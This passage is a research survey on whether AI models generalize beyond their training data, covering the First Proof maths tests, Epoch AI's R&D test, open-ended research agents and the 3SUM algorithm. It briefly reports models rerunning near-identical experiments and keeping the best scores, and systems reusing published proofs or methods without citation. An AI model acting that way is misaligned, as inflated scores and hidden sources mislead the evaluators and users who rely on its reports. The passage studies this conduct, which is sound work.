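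Larger models also have trouble with long plans. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which tests planning in grid worlds and now covers models from 2026, estimates the plan length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is about 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, 23 to 25 for the Claude models tested, 9 for GPT-5.4 and under 7 for the Llama and Qwen models. Accumulated errors alone could produce such limits, since a model that gets 97% of its actions right has about an even chance of completing a 24-action plan.

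A commercial model is also trained on far more kinds of task than any model trained in a small artificial world. Experiments on task diversity suggest that this difference could matter a great deal.

### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small models on a task from statistics. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples that follow a hidden rule,

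y = w · x + noise

where x is a list of eight numbers and w is a list of eight hidden weights. The model has to predict y for each new x from the examples before it. Every choice of w counts as a different task, so the researchers could control exactly how many tasks the model practised.

A model could succeed by remembering the training tasks and finding those that best fit the examples, or by learning a general method that works for any w. Suppose x is a single number and the only training tasks are y = x and y = 4x. The prompt then gives two examples from a new task, in which y is 2 when x is 1 and 4 when x is 2. When x is 3, a model that relies on remembered tasks will choose y = x, the closer fit, and predict 3, while a model that learned a general method will predict a number close to 6.

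Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they were relying on remembered tasks, and did badly on new ones. Models trained on many more tasks came close to the best possible general method. The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks pushed models further towards recall below that point, and towards the general method above it.

This happened even though recall is the best possible strategy for the training data, which contains no other tasks. The models lost a little accuracy on the training tasks and gained a lot on new ones. Kambhampati's description of language models as approximate retrieval fits these models below the switch but not above it. The data consisted only of numbers and contained no method to copy, so the models developed their method during training.

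However, the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in the values of w. The number of tasks required rose when x contained more numbers and fell when training penalized large weights. It also rose when the model had more layers or wider ones, probably because a bigger model has more room to memorize. This complicates the objection to small models, since a larger model may need more varied data before it generalizes.

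### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can handle new cases well and still have learned something narrower than the researchers hoped. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million series of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Zahavy cites this experiment. The paper dates from July 2025 and also appears in that year's proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Zhang dates it July 2026, apparently by mistake, since a reply from February 2026 already discusses it.

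The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. To see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The law is

force ∝ (mass of the planet × mass of the sun) ÷ distance²

A second program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that had received the true masses, velocities and relative positions.

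This comparison may be slightly unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model that sees only positions can hardly work it out. This does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and giving each interval its own token. The model then had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and did so poorly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

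What their models learned then depended on how many earlier positions they could use. A model that could use 100 represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which fits Kepler's description of orbits. A model that could use only the last two almost perfectly represented the force that Newton later used to explain them. The first model made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it over the model that had learned Newton's law.

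Newton's equations require exactly two positions, so the designers had supplied an important part of the answer. They also simplified the problem by giving every planet the same sun. They looked for the force inside the model, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could use it in a new task. The reply therefore shows that this kind of network can represent Newton's law when the designers remove the easier option of fitting ellipses, but not that it would find the law without such help. Fitting ellipses also generalizes, since it works for planets the model has never seen, but it would fail in a system with two suns, where orbits need not be ellipses.

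### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found little sign that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts, gave the reasoning models they examined abilities that the training text had not supplied. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. As training went on, the range of problems that a model could solve at all, which researchers usually estimate with pass@k, often shrank. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's output, could add new patterns of reasoning.

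The route-finding study likewise found that reinforcement learning never beat the best fine-tuned model on new maps or longer routes, and that the two methods led to the same kinds of mistakes. The advantage of reinforcement learning was that long training did not make the model worse, as long fine-tuning eventually did. On long routes, the model trained by reinforcement learning did only as well with ten attempts per route as the fine-tuned model did with one.

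But the maps were a poor test of reinforcement learning. The model trained this way practised on the same short routes as the fine-tuned model, so it was never rewarded for solving longer ones. A program could also supply a perfect answer to every question, whereas Tong and colleagues note that reinforcement learning helps most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Researchers could have given the model slightly longer routes each time it mastered the current length, without showing it any solutions.

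In principle, this kind of practice could greatly extend what a model can do. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It will solve a 3-step problem on 12.5% of its attempts, often enough for a checker to find correct answers to reward, but it will solve a 30-step problem only about once in a billion attempts. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the 30-step problem about 4% of the time, and training can continue from there. For anyone who needs the 30-step problem solved, going from one success in a billion attempts to one in 24 amounts to a new ability, even though one could say that reinforcement learning added nothing new because the base model could already do each step.

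In studies of existing models, nobody knows exactly what the base model had already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this problem with a fully controlled set-up for measuring the separate effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and a stage between them called mid-training. Models could extend their reasoning to a rare context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. On difficult problems outside the training range, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% for the same amount of computation.

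These findings suggest that reinforcement learning needs something to build on, but they don't show how far beyond that starting point it can take a model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that a suitable sequence of training problems can give a model abilities its base model lacks. The disagreement may be largely about which problems the model trains on and how many attempts the base model gets.

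### Training on data that no person wrote

Researchers can also train a model on artificial data before training it on ordinary language. If the model then learns English faster, even though the artificial data describes nothing, some of what it needs to learn does not have to come from human writing.

In an early version of this experiment, *Injecting structural hints* (2023) trained models the size of GPT-2 on a formal language before training them on English, Japanese or Basque. A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules. In a language of balanced brackets, for example, ( [ ] ) is allowed and ( [ ) is not. To predict the next bracket, a model has to keep track of which ones are still open, much as a reader of "the keys that the man lost" waits for the verb that belongs to "keys".

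In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that practice on formal languages could replace a larger amount of English. A model with 1 billion parameters given this practice predicted text as well as one trained only on natural language, and did better on grammar tests, with 33% fewer training tokens. But human knowledge had entered through the choice of data, because the formal languages that helped most had the same kinds of long-distance connections as human sentences.

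*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used data that looks much less like language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to a rule about their neighbours. For example, if a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise, the row 00100 becomes 01010 and then 10001. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network with random weights replaces the rule. A model trained on these grids sees only the grids themselves, so it must infer from earlier ones what the next will be, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

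Training first on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made models learn up to 1.6 times as fast. It helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text. The models had between 400 million and 3 billion parameters, and all of them still needed ordinary text afterwards to learn any words or facts. They learned to predict language more quickly, but this does not show that they could reason about anything new.

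Newer results cast doubt on even that benefit. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) reports that repeating natural text was more useful than training on any of the artificial data it tested, even when there was little natural text to repeat. Removing one part of the usual comparison set-up also improved the models trained only on natural language enough to match those trained on artificial data first. The models gradually lost what they had learned from artificial data once they began training on language, so the paper recommends against putting all the artificial data at the start.

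Hu and colleagues had found the opposite: components that formed during the formal-language stage were still crucial to the finished model's performance on grammar tests. Both findings could be right if the fading depends on how much natural-language training follows. Hu and colleagues trained their model on only about 1.6 billion tokens of natural text, and models can also forget test questions from early in training if training continues long enough.

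## Research problems whose answers were unpublished

Researchers who generate all of a model's training data know exactly what it contains, but this is usually practical only for small models. To test the strongest models, researchers can use questions whose answers nobody has published. A model can't have copied such an answer, though its training data may still contain the method for finding it.

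### Ten questions from working mathematicians

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They report that they had already solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answer online or presented it in a talk. Most of the questions came from lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one. The group posted encrypted answers and released readable versions on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and the systems could search the internet.

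The mathematicians tested the best public systems on many of the questions, allowing one attempt at each, and the systems struggled. OpenAI published its own attempts the day after the answers came out. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company believed, after hearing from experts, that at least five were probably correct. But nobody graded the submissions formally or checked how much help people had given the models, so the first round is weak evidence of what models can do alone.

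Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter second round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They chose ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, ran every system themselves and allowed no human help during the run. The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call public models many times) built by university teams. Each entrant had 24 hours. About 30 mathematicians then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which.

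On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade, meaning its proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. That figure is closer to a pass@4 than to any one system's success rate. But the organisers had kept only problems that several slightly weaker models failed to solve in 30 minutes, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of such lemmas would be. They planned a third round for August to October 2026.

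### How much of a proof was borrowed

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics". The answers were novel, but the problems varied greatly in how new the methods had to be.

One problem was close to a published result about paper Möbius bands. If someone gives a smooth strip of paper a half twist and joins the ends, without the paper passing through itself, the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Richard Schwartz proved this after it had been an open conjecture for almost 50 years. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the bending of paper with maps that distort each triangle in a strip, so that the published theorem no longer applied. The problem was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, and that someone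 who didn't know the proof might need years.

Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. Two never cited the paper, though they reused its labels for points and lines. This is data-derived competence, since the training data or a web search supplied a method that needed moderate changes. However, one of these solutions contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

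Another problem gives nearly the opposite picture. Suppose several people own all the shares in a company, and each attends a meeting with probability p, independently of the others. For which values of p is the chance that those present hold at least a fraction p of the shares always at least p, however the shares are divided? It fails for p = 0.4. With three equal owners, at least two must attend, and the chance of that is

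3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. The mathematicians who posed the problem, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had noticed a link to a conjecture from the 1980s about sums of numbers. A partial solution to that conjecture gave them a proof for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the statement holds when p is 1/n for any positive whole number n, and when p is 2/n for any whole number n of at least 6. The referees judged the mathematics correct and thought the 2/n cases were new. But ProofCouncil did not recognise the link to the old conjecture, even though its main tool was a special case of it. If models mostly retrieve, we would expect them to be better at recognising a well-known conjecture than at proving new cases without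 it.

The time people spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. One system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed equation that had taken a human team four to five weeks, and its proof differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work. Guth says the main novelty of the proof is a way to distinguish two problems that look alike. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled results in the literature. They also found that the systems' solutions often spelled out the routine steps and passed quickly over the hardest one.

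### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI ran a similar test in machine learning (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a human-written paper that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

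On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. It also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. If the score of a useless method varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average. The models wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores, so Owen and Bye excluded those gains.

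The SDPO paper's publication created a natural experiment, because only models with later knowledge cutoffs could have had SDPO in their training data. Nobody ran an ablation by training identical models with and without the paper. Newer models with knowledge of the paper did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without citing the source.

The newer models in this comparison are also more capable in general, so their higher scores don't measure the value of knowing the paper. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, which changes what the model knows without changing the model.

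Cutoff dates are also less precise than they look. The SDPO paper appeared online in January 2026. Jozefiak (2026), in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol's training cutoff as 16 February 2026, and *llm knowledge cutoff dates* puts the end of Fable 5's reliable knowledge in January. The paper could therefore have been in either model's training data. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which is about testing financial forecasting on past data, warns that neither a stated cutoff nor a model's own account of what it knows guarantees that a test is free of leaks. In this case a leak would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they were low.

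The low scores are also harder to interpret because no model matched SDPO's published result, even when it had memorised the paper or been given its text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. A model that thought of SDPO independently might therefore still have scored poorly, so 15% can't be read as a measure of inventiveness.

SDPO is also a demanding standard because it was chosen after it had succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try don't lead to a publishable method. A human control group with the same starting method and the same 3,000 hours of GPU time might also have achieved only a small part of the improvement.

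### Six days on an open question

Unlike SDPO, the research questions that *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave to agents had no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The second was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use, additional GPU time and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

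The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

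This result doesn't clearly support either explanation of models' abilities. The agents had the same early ideas as specialists, perhaps because they reasoned as the specialists did, or perhaps because those ideas come readily to anyone who has read the existing literature. The agents did worst at judging whether an experiment had answered the question and at deciding what to try when it hadn't. Published papers show little of this work because they mostly leave out abandoned attempts.

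Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches to the problems. NeurIPS reviewing is also inconsistent. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, each would have rejected about half of those the other accepted. But any committee would probably have rejected these two submissions for their unclear writing and unsupported conclusions.

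### Trimming an old algorithm

One of the mathematical results of 2026 concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Another result concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades without an improvement in either exponent, many computer scientists assumed that none was possible, and they used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard.

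Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both assumptions, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP, which is enough because the assumptions ruled out any such improvement. The improvement has no practical use yet, since doubling the length of a list multiplies the number of steps for 3SUM by 3.998 instead of 4.

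The work relies heavily on known results. Other researchers had already shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in networks, and that question into one about multiplying tables of numbers. Take a table with N rows and D columns and another with D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but the triangle question needs only N² ÷ √D of them. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

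| Method | Steps | When D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each needed entry separately | N² × √D | 10 N² |
| Compute the whole product with a fast method | Slightly more than N² | Slightly more than N² |
| New algorithm | N² ÷ D^0.063 | 0.75 N² |

The new algorithm takes fewer steps than the full product has entries, though the bound in the table applies only when N is enormous compared with D. Claude started from an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The new part was removing the operations that affect only unneeded entries and showing that few operations remain. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) cites both papers.

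The literature, and so probably the training data, therefore contained all the ingredients but no ready method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to trim matrix algorithms in a similar way, using other identities, and failed. The literature also treated the triangle question as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field, so a model that reproduced the prevailing view would have produced the answer that the algorithm could not exist.

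An Anthropic employee told the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. The session ran for 16 million output tokens without human input. Two computer scientists later simplified and strengthened the result, and Claude verified the main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

Companies announce successes like this one and say little about failed attempts. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample of conjectures from human mathematicians. Selective reporting can skew estimates of how often models succeed, but a proof can still be new even if many earlier attempts failed.

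### Results that were older than they looked

Novelty is easy to overstate because a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left open by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. The search was useful, since some of the papers were obscure, but it was not evidence that the model could prove anything new.

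The organisers of First Proof also had to guard against problems with published answers, since an author who has just proved something may not know that it was already in print. They dropped one candidate problem from the second round because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

Borrowed methods can be harder to detect than borrowed answers. In the second round of First Proof, referees found missing or incorrect citations in solutions to eight of the ten problems. On a problem in computability theory, two systems gave correct solutions that resembled published work by Turetsky, which neither cited. A referee thought it reasonably likely but not certain that the systems had encountered this work. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid but can't show where its ideas came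 from. If a model leaves out its sources, as two systems did with Schwartz's paper, only a specialist who knows the literature can tell how much of the method is new.

### Recombining old ideas and forming new ones

The 3SUM result only recombines what people had written. Sceptics can accept all these proofs and still object that this is all the models did, but that objection would also disqualify a great deal of human mathematics. Several of the human solutions in First Proof are recombinations too. One carries an argument about groups over to a different kind of algebraic object. Another combines a trick from one author's doctoral thesis with a construction by two other mathematicians, and according to the solution, the proof is short once the two are combined.

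The amount of work needed to recombine known ideas is a more useful test. De novo generalization requires that the data contain neither the answer nor a ready method, so a solution can qualify even if it uses known ideas. Schwartz's problem doesn't meet this standard because the published proof showed almost every step. The 3SUM algorithm does, since specialists who knew the literature had tried a similar approach and failed. Their failure is better evidence that the algorithm was far from the training data than any measure of text similarity.

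Producing new concepts is a harder standard to meet. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that the most important parts of research are finding the question and building a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman, for example, proved the Poincaré conjecture only after William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that changes their shape. First Proof tests only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework already exist. Its organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether a model can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A quick test may be impossible, since mathematicians often learn the value of a definition only after years of using it.

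As far as the published accounts show, none of the results described here required a new framework of that kind. Most mathematicians' work does not require one either, so this limits what the evidence covers but does not yet show that models differ from people.

### Why checkable fields may favour models

Mathematics has an advantage over most research because a program can check a formal proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on one attempt in a thousand. With 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^5000), and the program can discard the rest. The same model would be of little use if a specialist had to read every attempt. Automatic checking also helps during training, because reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts and the program can identify them.

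A score alone is not enough for models to do well. They did badly on Epoch AI's task, which had a score, but where each check required an expensive training run and gave a noisy result. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task with much cheaper checks, in which models try to shorten the training time of a small image classifier. Earlier models made shallow changes to the existing solution, while Fable 5 introduced innovations. So Fable 5, which failed to match SDPO, could find improvements when it could test them quickly.

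Agents may be able to supply some of the missing checks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. AI reviews might therefore be usable as rewards for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

The fields differ in more than how answers are checked. The mathematical problems were precisely stated, while the agents in the NeurIPS study had to decide what would count as an answer. The models also differed. An unreleased research model found the 3SUM algorithm, while public models attempted the machine-learning tasks. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model both precise and open-ended questions in the same field. For example, they could ask it to prove an unpublished theorem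 and, separately, to decide which theorem would be worth proving.
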